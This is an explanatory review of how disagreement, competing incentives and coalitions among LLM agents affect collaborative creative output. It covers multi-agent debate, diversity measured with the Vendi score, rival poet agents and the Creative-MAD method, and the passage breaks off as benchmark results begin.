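# Coordination conflicts among LLM agents in collaborative generation: disagreement, competing incentives and coalitions

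## What counts as conflict between agents, and how its effect on output is measured

A large language model (LLM) writes by predicting what is likely to follow the text it receives. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop, with its own instructions and a memory of the exchange so far. In the loop that *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes, a program gives the model the user's request, the latest observation and a summary of earlier steps. The model writes some reasoning and an action, the program carries out the action, and the result goes into the next input. When several agents share a task, much of each agent's input is text the others wrote.

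Coordination conflict occurs when agents sharing a task pull its output in incompatible directions because of differing views, rewards, instructions or loyalties. For example, three agents writing a short story about a lighthouse keeper might draft different endings. In one she drowns, in another she is rescued, and in the third her fate is left unknown. Only one ending can be used. The difference may come from the agents' personas, which are the roles, expertise or personalities assigned in their instructions. One agent might write as a tragedian and another as a children's author. If all three are instructed to produce the best story, this is a disagreement, because they differ over the text but their rewards don't conflict. If the agent whose ending is chosen gains a point and the other two lose one, the agents have competing incentives, because one agent's success lowers another's. If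 two agents agree to back the rescue, or repeatedly support each other's paragraphs without an agreement, they form a coalition. A faction is a coalition based on a shared identity label, such as "blue team", that has no bearing on the story.

Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, classify group work by the agents' objectives. In cooperation the objectives combine into a shared goal, in competition they differ and may clash, and "coopetition" mixes the two, as in a negotiation. Their formula for competition requires only that no two agents have the same objective, which is too broad to identify conflict. A researcher and a translator working on one article have different objectives without being in conflict, and Tran and colleagues use agents for writing, translation and research as an example of cooperation.

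In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. They define conflict as any outcome among agents with partly overlapping interests that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. This definition suits a catalogue of risks but not the question of whether conflict can improve a story, because it makes every conflict a failure.

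### Conflict and plain coordination failure

Agents can also ruin shared work when they are working toward the same goal. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, catalogued failures in seven multi-agent frameworks and found many in which an agent did not pass on a fact its partner needed, lost track of the earlier conversation, or repeated a step. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures they recorded. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, measures duplicated effort by the duplicate-work rate, the share of completed tasks that a teammate had already completed.

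Software offers a purer example of conflict without any real difference in preferences. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), two programmers each delegate a separate job on the same code to their own agent. One agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the code that calls the function expects a dictionary. The edits merge cleanly, but the program does not work.

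*CooperBench* (Khatua and Zhu, 2026) tested leading coding agents of early 2026 on more than 600 collaborative tasks. Success rates were on average 30% lower when agents worked together than when one agent did both jobs. No agent stood to gain from the other's failure, and Khatua and Zhu traced the loss to vague or badly timed messages, broken commitments, and wrong expectations about what the partner was doing.

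A rough way to separate the two is to imagine that every message arrives on time and every agent knows exactly what the others are doing. The agents would stop duplicating work and sort out the list and the dictionary, but they would still disagree about the lighthouse keeper's ending. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments of both kinds. In its Map Task, a guide describes a route in words to a follower who cannot see it, and the only difficulty is being understood. In DayTrader, each agent divides its money between a private investment and a group fund with higher collective returns, so even agents that understood each other perfectly would have a reason to keep money out of the fund.

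Some cases are hard to classify with this test. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. This is a coordination conflict because the models shared a goal but pulled in incompatible directions, yet one message beforehand could have prevented it. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have a common interest, one can announce its move and the rest can follow. Three authors who want different endings can do that too, but the story then gets whichever ending was announced first.

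### Why creativity researchers took up the question

Engineers have mostly treated conflict between agents as a waste of time, to be ended by negotiation or a central controller. *Creativity in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the first survey of its subject, instead identifies critique loops, competitive incentives and coalition-forming as sources of creativity. It suggests that a controlled clash of perspectives could drive novelty, much as it does in human brainstorming.

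In 2025 the claim that competition and coalitions feed creativity was largely a hypothesis, and the survey's evidence for it was thin. Directly after naming the three sources, the survey gave the example of a screenwriting system with a writer, an editor and actors, which illustrates critique but involves no prize or alliance. The debate systems it cited under "creative conflicts" were mainly built to reduce false statements or to answer counter-intuitive questions. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that existing debate methods used small groups, had no protocol for managing coalitions that emerge during the process, did not learn from past conflicts, and gave human users no way to adjust the level of conflict.

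### The standard debate procedure

Most later experiments modify multi-agent debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure as follows.

1. Several copies of a model answer the same question independently.
2. A program collects the answers and shows each agent what the others wrote.
3. Each agent gets an instruction to use those answers as additional information and write an updated response.
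4. The second and third steps repeat for a set number of rounds, and the group's common answer becomes the final one.

One of their examples is a puzzle about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the first round, one agent answered 225 gems and the other answered 595, which is correct. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrected its count of rubies but made a new mistake about the emeralds and got 560. In the third round, it accepted 595.

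Du and colleagues tested debate among three agents over two rounds, a limit they chose because of the expense. Debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8%, while a majority vote without debate reached 69.0%. These figures are for the ChatGPT of 2023 and are out of date, but two observations about the procedure have held up better. The agents nearly always converged, though nothing guarantees that they will, and Du and colleagues called them "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

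*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), from the same month, describes a variant that requires agents to argue "tit for tat" while a judge, also a model, manages the exchange and decides on the final answer. The method worked best with a modest level of opposition and a judge that could end the debate early.

Agents that agree readily are a problem when the first answer proposed is wrong. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 failed debates, on subjects such as medicine, finance, coding and ethics, with 500 successful ones. Premature consensus, meaning agreement before the agents have explored the alternatives, appeared in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups. The failed debates tended to go wrong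 in round two, when agents first saw each other's answers. These findings are correlational, and hard questions may well produce both early agreement and wrong answers. They also concern tasks that have a correct answer. Agents solving the gem puzzle should converge on 595, but when three authors converge on the rescue, it only means that they have stopped considering other endings.

### Quality and diversity

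Quality is how good a single output is. For code, it can be tested. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* uses joint correctness, which requires the final program to satisfy both programmers' requirements. Stories have no such test, so researchers ask people or a model to rate them. Many borrow criteria from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a psychological test that scores the number of relevant ideas, the number of distinct categories they fall into, their rarity and their detail. Lin and colleagues note that human ratings capture qualities like emotional resonance but are slow, costly and variable. Model judges are cheaper but have their own biases. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* found that a model may not judge fairly when the debating agents run on different models.

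Diversity can be measured within a session or across runs. Diversity within a session is how much the agents differ from one another while they work. Diversity across runs is how much the final outputs of separate sessions on the same task differ. Three agents writing a story might disagree over the lighthouse keeper in every session and produce very different drafts, yet end all fifty sessions with a rescue. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar pattern among agents writing research proposals. Over the rounds, the ideas within a session spread out around a centre that gradually stabilised, while the finished proposals from different sessions became more alike. A study that measures only one kind of diversity can therefore get the sign of the effect wrong.

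Quality and diversity can move in opposite directions, partly because of how they are measured. A judge rates outputs one at a time, so a system that returns the same excellent story fifty times gets the highest score for quality and the lowest for diversity. Fifty pages of unrelated nonsense would get the opposite scores. Debate can probably also raise quality while narrowing creative output, because revising a draft until every peer accepts it removes oddities along with mistakes. The standard definition of creativity, which Franceschelli and Musolesi take from the psychologists Runco and Jaeger, requires both originality and effectiveness, so neither measure can replace the other.

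The range of ideas and their quality can vary separately even before agents interact. Chen and colleagues compared proposals from single models and found that stronger alignment, the training that fits a model to human preferences, narrowed the range of ideas but left their quality about the same. Models with more random variation covered a wider range, but the quality of their proposals was less predictable.

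### The Vendi score

Researchers usually measure diversity in these experiments with the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted from ecology in *The Vendi Score*. Ecologists calculate the "effective number" of species in a population, which is only slightly above one for a forest where one of ten species makes up nearly all the trees. The Vendi score applies the same idea to texts or images, using the similarities between them instead of species labels.

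The calculation starts from *n* items and a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly dissimilar ones. For texts, a model usually turns each one into a list of numbers, an embedding, and the similarity comes from comparing those lists. The similarities fill an *n* × *n* matrix *K*. Dividing *K* by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ (numbers that describe how its content spreads over independent directions) are never negative and add up to 1. They behave like a probability distribution and so have an entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread. The Vendi score is the exponential of that entropy:

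VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

It runs from 1, when all items are identical, to *n*, when all are completely dissimilar.

Two story endings with similarity *s* give eigenvalues of (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. At *s* = 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.199, and the score is about 1.22, so the two endings count as little more than one idea. At *s* = 0.2, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is about 0.673, and the score is about 1.96, or nearly two ideas. The score does not change linearly with similarity. At *s* = 0.5, halfway between identical and unrelated, it is already about 1.75.

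In the proposal experiments, Chen and colleagues ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics for every setting. They also asked five experts which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, and the Vendi score matched the experts' judgments in 87% of the comparisons. This is good evidence for using the score on research proposals, but weaker evidence for using it on fiction. The score reflects only the differences that the chosen similarity function detects, and two stories can share all their vocabulary but differ in the one event that matters. Scores from sets of different sizes are also not directly comparable, because the maximum score is *n*. Since nonsense can be varied too, Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

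### Cost

Conflict adds rounds of discussion, which use more tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill what a model reads and writes. Three agents debating for two rounds make at least six calls to the model, compared with one for a single agent, and each added agent gives the others more to read. *ToMAS* (2026), summarising earlier comparisons in areas such as software repair, reports that simpler systems generally perform better when cost and computing are equal. Generating many answers from one model and keeping the best often works as well as using a team, or better.

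If three agents that disagree produce a better story than one agent working alone, the improvement may come only from having six drafts instead of one. A fairer test of conflict lets the single agent spend the same number of tokens on extra drafts. The best draft then has to be chosen, so the judging should count toward the token budget too.

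## Teams that may agree, modify or replace an idea: a test judged by people

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of LLM agents with 341 from human teams and 179 from single agents. The human teams had three or six members and up to 12 minutes to discuss a problem and submit one solution. The agents worked on the same six problems. Two were about society (plastic waste and educational inequality), two were about business (supply chains and staff turnover), and two were so odd that a model was unlikely to have memorised an answer (a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry", and a discovery that singing in the shower for 20 minutes is good for health). Every team had to produce one idea that was both novel and useful. No agent had a reward of its own, so any conflict between agents was disagreement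 rather than a result of competing incentives.

A model rewrote every idea in plain language in under 100 words, so that style would not give away its source. Five trained people then scored each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing who or what had produced it. Hu and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each problem and multiplied novelty by usefulness to get a creativity score. An idea with 0.5 for novelty and 0.6 for usefulness gets 0.30, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.09.

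LLM teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151. Nearly all of the gap was in novelty (0.532 against 0.309), since the two groups scored about the same on usefulness. But this result is weak evidence about teamwork between agents, because single agents also beat the human teams easily, averaging between 0.253 and 0.306 depending on the model. Comparisons between LLM teams with different discussion rules are more relevant to disagreement.

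### Five sets of rules

In most of the 71 set-ups, the agents began by proposing ideas and rating them from 1 to 10. Under the "no discussion" rule they stopped there, and the idea with the highest average rating won. Agents could disagree in their ratings but never had to answer an objection.

Progressive improvement adds two more steps. Each agent writes five radically new ideas, with instructions to put novelty ahead of usefulness. The agents then rate all the ideas for novelty and refine the top ones to make them more useful. Here too, agents express disagreement mainly through their ratings.

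In open discussion, agents talk freely for 30 or 60 turns. A randomly chosen agent then merges the whole conversation into a single idea. Agents can object to anything but don't have to, and merging may obscure their disagreements.

In instructed discussion, agents discuss one idea at a time. Each agent in turn must agree with the idea, modify it or replace it, and must give a reason for any change. Modifications must be major. The discussion ends when all the agents agree or the turns run out, so one dissenter can keep it going. In some set-ups, the program disabled the "agree" option for the first 30 rounds.

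In iterative refinement, agents handle disagreement by proposing and rating competing ideas, without having to argue against the current one. At each turn, one agent proposes an idea meant to be more creative than the existing ones, and all the agents rate it alongside the current idea and a few recent ones. The highest-rated idea becomes the current one, so a team can return to an idea it dropped earlier. The process stops when the same idea has been rated highest for three rounds in a row (six in larger teams) or the turns run out.

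### What discussion added

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and o3, two OpenAI models from 2025 that are now well behind the best available. GPT-4.1 answers directly, while o3 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers ran o3 at low and high reasoning effort, and also formed mixed teams from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The table gives the average creativity scores of three-agent teams whose members had different personas, alongside single-agent scores.

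| | GPT-4.1 | o3-low | o3-high | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.253 | 0.289 | 0.306 | – |
| No discussion | 0.212 | 0.331 | 0.322 | 0.313 |
| Open discussion | 0.224 | 0.307 | 0.329 | 0.283 |
| Instructed discussion | 0.277 | 0.341 | 0.345 | 0.295 |
| Progressive improvement | 0.296 | 0.332 | 0.324 | 0.308 |
| Iterative refinement | 0.308 | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.309 |

The rules mattered a lot for GPT-4.1, whose score rose from 0.212 without discussion to 0.308 with iterative refinement. They hardly mattered for o3-high, which did about as well in open discussion as under the stricter rules. *AI teams significantly outperform human teams at creative problem-solving*, a summary from C2D3, the Cambridge research centre that helped fund the work, states that AI teams "need guidance on how to collaborate". That fits GPT-4.1 much better than o3-high.

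GPT-4.1's rise also overstates the benefit of discussion, because the starting point was so low. Teams that did not discuss their ideas and teams in open discussion both scored below a single GPT-4.1 agent. The undiscussed ideas scored highest of any GPT-4.1 group on usefulness (0.674) but only 0.313 on novelty. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 needs external structure to produce creative ideas. This can't be the whole explanation, since a single agent did better without such structure.

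The vote may have lowered creativity if the agents rated safe, practical ideas highest. In half of these teams, the agents also wrote their ideas without seeing one another's, which lowered creativity by 0.033 on average across the models. If the drop was the same for GPT-4.1, teams whose agents did see one another's ideas would still have averaged only about 0.23. Personas may explain some of the remaining gap, because all these teams had them and they made GPT-4.1's ideas less novel in other comparisons. Hu and colleagues report no direct test of the gap between 0.212 and 0.253.

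Each model's best team set-up beat its single agent, by 0.045 for GPT-4.1, 0.056 for o3-low and 0.039 for o3-high. (The GPT-4.1 figure uses a team average of 0.298 instead of 0.308, probably because it covers more kinds of team.) By this measure, o3 gained about as much from teams as GPT-4.1 did. But most of o3-low's gain, and some of o3-high's, appeared even when the agents only proposed ideas and voted.

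Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models need less discussion because they already deliberate internally. They cite *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which examined the written reasoning of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems. Both models shifted perspective and reconciled opposing views far more often than comparable models without reasoning training. When rewriting a sentence, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own word choices and weighed "cast" against "flung" before settling on "hurled". But most of the problems were in logic, mathematics and science, and the study did not include o3. The results for the mixed teams, made up entirely of reasoning models, fit the explanation, as no form of discussion raised their average above the score without discussion. However, o3 differs from GPT-4.1 in more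 than its reasoning, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

### Attempts to increase disagreement

Hu and colleagues came closest to manipulating disagreement itself when they disabled the "agree" option. If early agreement had been holding the teams back, as it may have done in the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, blocking it should have helped. But the scores of teams that had to keep revising for 30 rounds and teams that could agree at once differed by only 0.0002. An agent that can't agree has to write a revision even if it sees nothing wrong with the idea, so this tests forced revision more than real dissent.

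Giving teams a pool of five ready-made alternatives made no difference either. In another variant, the agents that had not yet agreed rated how much they wanted to speak, and the one with the highest rating went next. This lowered creativity by about 0.015 compared with random order, perhaps because it favoured confident agents.

Personas are the usual way to make copies of one model disagree. Hu and colleagues based theirs on real participants and tested them in GPT-4.1 teams. Teams with different personas scored about the same as teams with none (0.267 versus 0.269), but their winning ideas were less novel (0.480 versus 0.541) and more useful (0.585 versus 0.534). Teams whose members all had the same persona shifted in the same way, so the shift seems to come from having a persona rather than from differences between the agents. Hu and colleagues think a persona may push an agent toward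 realistic solutions that suit its role.

By contrast, *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) reports that more varied personas, larger groups and longer exchanges all increased the diversity of research ideas, and that more varied critics made the final proposals more feasible. The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues measured quality, not diversity. The 2025 paper's evidence on quality is weaker because its only judge was GPT-4.

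GPT-4.1 teams of three and six had similar creativity scores (0.280 and 0.271). The larger teams' ideas were more novel but less useful. Larger human teams had less novel but more useful ideas, and their overall creativity was slightly lower, a difference that could easily be chance. These scores do not show whether larger groups keep arriving at the same few ideas.

### Conversations as paths

To see what the better conversations had in common, Hu and colleagues turned each turn into an embedding and treated the conversation as a path through the resulting space. They did this for 3,574 LLM conversations held under the open, instructed and iterative rules, and for 308 human ones. Two of their nine measures matter most here. If *eᵢ* is the embedding of turn *i*, *ē* is the average of all *n* turns, and cos is the cosine similarity (1 for two embeddings that point the same way), then:

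global coherence = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*eᵢ*, *ē*)

path length = Σ (1 − cos(*eᵢ*, *eᵢ₊₁*))

Global coherence is high when every turn stays near one theme. Path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive turns. A conversation that goes back and forth between two ideas ten times has a long path but explores no more ideas than one that discusses each idea once.

Conversations that ranged more widely, with lower global coherence, produced more creative ideas. With the problem and the other measures held constant, each standard deviation increase in global coherence was associated with a drop in creativity of 0.40 standard deviations for LLM teams and 0.46 for human teams. Longer paths were associated with slightly less creative ideas in LLM teams, by 0.12 standard deviations, and made no clear difference in human teams. Human teams had more creative ideas when each turn followed smoothly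 from the last, but this did not matter for LLM teams.

Much of the pattern in LLM teams reflects which LLM was used and which discussion rules applied. When Hu and colleagues controlled for both, the coefficient for global coherence shrank from −0.40 to −0.12. The nine measures alone explained 8.6% of the variation in creativity. Adding the problem, the LLM and the discussion rules to the statistical model raised this to 32.6%.

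They illustrate the pattern with two instructed discussions about plastic waste among GPT-4.1 agents. The better one, rated 0.551, started with a scheme that paid people credits for their waste. It moved on to blockchain tokens, chips in packaging and DNA tags, and ended with floating gardens whose plants and microbes consume plastic. The worse one, rated 0.090, began with neighbourhood recycling hubs, which became a hackathon, an augmented-reality quest, a game show, a world championship and finally a global relay. (The appendix appears to have the headings of the two transcripts the wrong way round, but the descriptions in the main text make clear which is which.)

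In the worse conversation, the agents rejected the current idea eight times in a row before anyone agreed. In the better one, an agent agreed as early as the fifth turn, but the next agent replaced the idea anyway. The frequent changes in the worse conversation did not produce a wide range of ideas, because each new version kept the premise of the one before. These two examples are hand-picked, but they also show a possible flaw in the measure. Every "agree" turn has the same short text, which is unlike the text of any idea. If Hu and colleagues embedded those turns with the others, a conversation with many agreements could appear to range more widely than its ideas did.

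### Conflict or selection

GPT-4.1's gain under iterative refinement is good evidence that the rules of a discussion can affect the result, but much weaker evidence that disagreement does. The five sets of rules also differ in how many ideas a team considers, how strongly they encourage novelty, and whether the team finally chooses one idea or merges several. Under iterative refinement, a team may go through 30 candidates and keep the one with the highest ratings, which could work well even if the agents never disagreed. Hu and colleagues do not report whether teams with more frequent disagreement produced better ideas under the same rules.

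The advantage over single agents is also somewhat uncertain, because Hu and colleagues picked each model's best set-up after seeing the scores, and the highest of several averages tends to be partly luck. Their p-values, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, were 0.006 for GPT-4.1, 0.003 for o3-low and 0.04 for o3-high. Multiplying each by five, a simple correction for choosing the best of five set-ups, keeps the first two below the usual threshold of 0.05 but raises the one for o3-high to 0.20. A new experiment that fixed the rules in advance would resolve the uncertainty.

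The single agents also did not get to write as many drafts as a team. Hu and colleagues found that the number of tokens used did not explain the differences between discussion rules, but they checked this only among teams that held discussions. Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026) made a more equal comparison in *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*. They gave one agent and groups of agents the same list of perspectives on 300 open-ended questions, such as what would happen if people could read minds, and required the same number of answers. A single agent that wrote all its answers in one pass got the highest Vendi scores, a measure of diversity. Agents that wrote in isolation repeated one another the most, and with 16 answers per question they cost about 8.5 times as much. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to what each agent could see, since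 a model can avoid repeating an answer only if it can see that answer. They did not measure the quality of the answers.

*Structured Creativity Methods for Multi-Agent LLMs* tests brainwriting, a method in which participants build on one another's written ideas. Four separate agents using it produced the most original ideas, according to LLM judges. One model playing all four parts achieved roughly 70% of the same gain.

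## Keeping writers apart: rival poets and debaters who read their most distant peers

Agents that run on the same model tend to write similar things, even when they never see one another's drafts, as with the isolated writers in Cui and colleagues' comparison. In two experiments, researchers tried to make such agents write differently from one another, without giving them anything to win or lose. In one, poets avoid the style of a rival group. In the other, debaters keep a fixed way of thinking and read only the drafts least like their own.

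### Poets with friends and foes

Zhang and Eger (2024), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Poetry Generation in Non-Cooperative Environments*, ran what they describe as the first experiment with LLM poets that oppose one another. The study is mainly of historical interest because the models it used, GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long outdated. Zhang and Eger (2025) added ratings of the poems' quality in a journal version with the same title.

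Four agents form two groups of two. Each agent has a positive link to the other member of its group, a "friend" whose work it learns from, and negative links to the two agents in the other group, its "foes". In each of four iterations, every agent writes 400 poems and then updates itself on what the others wrote.

For the GPT-2 agents, friendship works through training and hostility works through word choice. Zhang and Eger first trained the model on 123,000 four-line extracts from human poems, then gave each agent further training on its own sample of 7,500. After each iteration, an agent trains on its own recent poems and its friend's. While it writes, it scores every possible next word, and a program changes those scores according to what the foes would have written:

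new score = own score + α × (own score − foes' average score)

The number α sets the strength of the hostility. Suppose an agent gives "thy" and "the" a score of 2 each, which makes them equally likely, while its foe gives "thy" 3 and "the" 1. With α = 2, the agent's score for "thy" falls to 0 and its score for "the" rises to 4. If these were the only two words available, the agent would now choose "the" about 98% of the time.

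For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the prompt establishes both friend and foe links. In "chain prompting", an agent reads a friend's poem and writes something similar, then reads a foe's poem and rewrites its own to differ as much as possible in topic, meaning, emotion or imagery. "Joint prompting" presents the friend's and foe's poems together. Zhang and Eger suspected that this could backfire, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one.

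### Diversity and novelty of the poems

Zhang and Eger measured diversity by dividing the number of different words in a set of poems by the total number of words, and did the same for pairs of adjacent words. They measured novelty as the share of words and pairs that did not occur in the training poems. The table gives the GPT-2 agents' average scores over the four iterations and their scores before any interaction.

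| | Different words | Different pairs | New words | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before interaction | 0.171 | 0.785 | 0.061 | 0.190 |
| Friends only (α = 0) | 0.120 | 0.665 | 0.035 | 0.139 |
| Friends and foes (α = 2) | 0.167 | 0.713 | 0.092 | 0.237 |

Training on a friend's poems narrowed the agents' vocabulary. Adding foes offset nearly all of the loss in single words and about 40% of the loss in word pairs, but the poems never became more diverse than at the start. Zhang and Eger highlight an increase in diversity of 3.0 to 3.7 percentage points, but they measure it from the first iteration to the fourth, after the initial drop. Novelty, however, rose above its starting level.

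The benefit also depended on how many agents took part in the word-choice calculation. The share of different words fell back to 0.123 with three agents instead of two, and was 0.171 with four, so variety did not rise steadily with more opposition.

New word combinations can also be nonsense. One hostile agent wrote, "Who'd the hand that's to feed him must?" In the journal version, two readers with backgrounds in literature rated 32 poems on a five-point scale, and GPT-4o-mini rated 640. Averaged over the iterations, the readers' fluency scores were 3.27 with foes and 3.69 without, and the model's were 3.50 and 3.92. The model also scored the hostile agents lower on coherence, meaning and poetic character, while the readers found them slightly more coherent. Zhang and Eger emphasise that quality held steady from one iteration to the next, but the gap between the two settings matters more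 here because it suggests that hostility increased variety and somewhat reduced fluency.

GPT-4 agents also used a wider vocabulary when they had a foe. Their share of different pairs was 0.598 with only a friend's poem to imitate and 0.653 with only a foe's poem to avoid. With both poems, it rose to 0.817 under joint prompting and 0.876 under chain prompting. Reading two poems instead of one may have helped more than the hostility did, since agents with only a foe scored well below those with both.

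Mixing models also had a large effect. Under joint prompting, the share of different words rose from 0.336 with GPT-4 alone to 0.511 when GPT-3.5 and a Llama 3 model were added.

### Whether the groups developed their own styles

The GPT-2 groups did diverge. The similarity between poems from opposing groups fell by 8.8 percentage points over the iterations with foes, compared with 4.1 points without them. More than 26% of group A's poems contained archaic forms such as "thou" or "dost", compared with about 10%, and falling, in group B. Group A used words like "nature" and "pleasant" more often, while group B wrote more about God, the sea and the sky.

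With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, poems became more alike both within groups and between them. Both groups settled into rhymed verse with openings like "Beneath the" and "Lost in". Zhang and Eger wondered whether the starting poems had been too similar, so they gave one GPT-3.5 group poems by Edgar Allan Poe and the other poems by children under 12. After one iteration, the group given children's poems still sounded like a child, writing about a butterfly landing on a hand. By the fourth, it was producing lines like "Beneath the starlit sky, a solitary figure stands".

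Zhang and Eger conclude that large models tend to ignore their personas and fall back on what they learned in training. The GPT-2 calculation also constrains an agent more tightly than an instruction does, because it changes the odds of every word. An agent told to be different can comply by replacing "moonlight" with "starlight". A current model might follow the instruction better, but the study shows that telling agents to be rivals does not guarantee that they will write differently.

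### Why debate can make separate runs alike

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, asked how the standard debate procedure affects creative work. In their version, five agents each write a draft, read all the others and revise their own twice. A judge running on the same model then picks one draft as the output.

They give two reasons why the drafts in a session converge. The first, which they call identity drift, is that agents with identical prompts differ only through random variation in their wording, so nothing holds them to their first idea. The second, which they call majority pull, is that every agent reads every draft, so the most common idea gets the most exposure. Some of the convergence also comes from agents following instructions, because the prompt in each round tells them to combine the best elements of the other ideas and build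 their new answer on the result.

This explains why drafts become alike within a session, but not why separate sessions should end up with the same answer. Five agents could all settle on the lighthouse keeper's rescue in one session and on her drowning in the next. Nguyen and colleagues offer a formal result that a fall in diversity within sessions necessarily lowers diversity across them. They assume that the sessions share no information, that the prompt stays the same, and that random sampling of words is the only source of variation.

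1. Debate makes the drafts in each session more alike.
2. The judge must therefore choose from a narrow pool.
3. The chosen outputs of different sessions become more alike.
4. The Vendi score across sessions therefore falls toward 1, its minimum.

The fourth step is sound, but the third does not follow from the second. If all the agents in every session copy the first agent's draft, diversity within each session is as low as it can be, yet the outputs vary across sessions exactly as much as a single agent's would. This example meets all the stated assumptions, so the result is not a theorem as it stands. Diversity within sessions is not sufficient either, as Chen and colleagues showed with their proposal writers.

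The argument also assumes that separate sessions tend to produce similar outputs, and there is some evidence that they do. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that models repeat themselves and resemble one another. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of that evidence, but they also found that models strongly favour certain answers. When they asked 15 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

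Following the majority would strengthen a favourite like this. Suppose each of five agents independently starts with the river 80% of the time and the group always adopts the majority's choice. The river then wins in about 94% of sessions, and the share left for anything else falls from 20% to 6%. If several metaphors were equally popular at first, the agents in each session would still settle on one, but no metaphor would be favoured across sessions. Whether debate narrows the range of outputs should therefore depend on how strongly the model prefers one answer at the start.

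The loss Nguyen and colleagues measured was consistent but mostly small. They tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on four kinds of task. In all eight comparisons, standard debate had a Vendi score across runs 1% to 9% lower than a single agent's. With a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, the loss on scientific ideas was 15%. The loss grew with longer debates. From one round to five, Qwen3-8B's Vendi score on scientific ideas fell from 2.54 to 2.38, while its quality score rose from 69.9 to 78.0.

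The judge does not seem to be responsible, because diversity stayed close to the single agent's when the judge chose among five drafts written independently. Using different models does not remove the effect either. With five agents from different model families, debate scored 3.29 on scientific ideas, compared with 3.41 for choosing among their independent drafts.

### Creative-MAD: fixed lenses and distant peers

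Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is Creative-MAD, where MAD stands for multi-agent debate. It changes the standard procedure in two ways.

Each agent gets a "cognitive lens" to counter identity drift. The lens is a mode of thinking that the agent keeps throughout the session, and the prompt repeats it in every round. The analytical agent looks for structure and evidence, the emotional agent looks for human feeling, and the critical agent questions assumptions. The analogical agent borrows from distant fields, and the practical agent asks what would work. Unlike a persona such as "economist" or "lawyer", which defines what an agent knows, a lens defines how it approaches the task.

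To counter the pull toward the majority, each agent reads only the two drafts least similar to its own. A program selects these drafts anew each round, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

Suppose five agents have drafted endings for the lighthouse story. A fishing boat rescues the keeper in A's ending, villagers rescue her in B's, and a passing ship rescues her in C's. She drowns in D's, and her fate remains unknown in E's. The table below gives made-up similarities between the endings, and its last column shows what each agent would read.

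| | A | B | C | D | E | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (boat) | – | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.40 | E, D |
| B (villagers) | 0.90 | – | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.42 | E, D |
| C (ship) | 0.85 | 0.88 | – | 0.52 | 0.38 | E, D |
| D (drowning) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.52 | – | 0.60 | B, A |
| E (unknown) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.60 | – | C, A |

The three agents that wrote rescues no longer reinforce one another, and each has to consider both alternatives. But D and E now read only rescues, whereas in standard debate D would also have seen E's open ending. The selection rule therefore protects minority ideas by spreading them to the majority, but it doesn't shield the agents that wrote them from the majority's idea.

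### Results on four kinds of creative task

The four benchmarks cover scientific ideas based on a single keyword, argumentative essays, practical problems to solve using a few household objects, and general creative writing. Each has 250 or 300 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues ran every method 15 times per prompt and calculated Vendi scores for groups of five outputs, so the maximum score is 5. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, rated quality on three criteria per benchmark, and they report these ratings on a 100-point scale.

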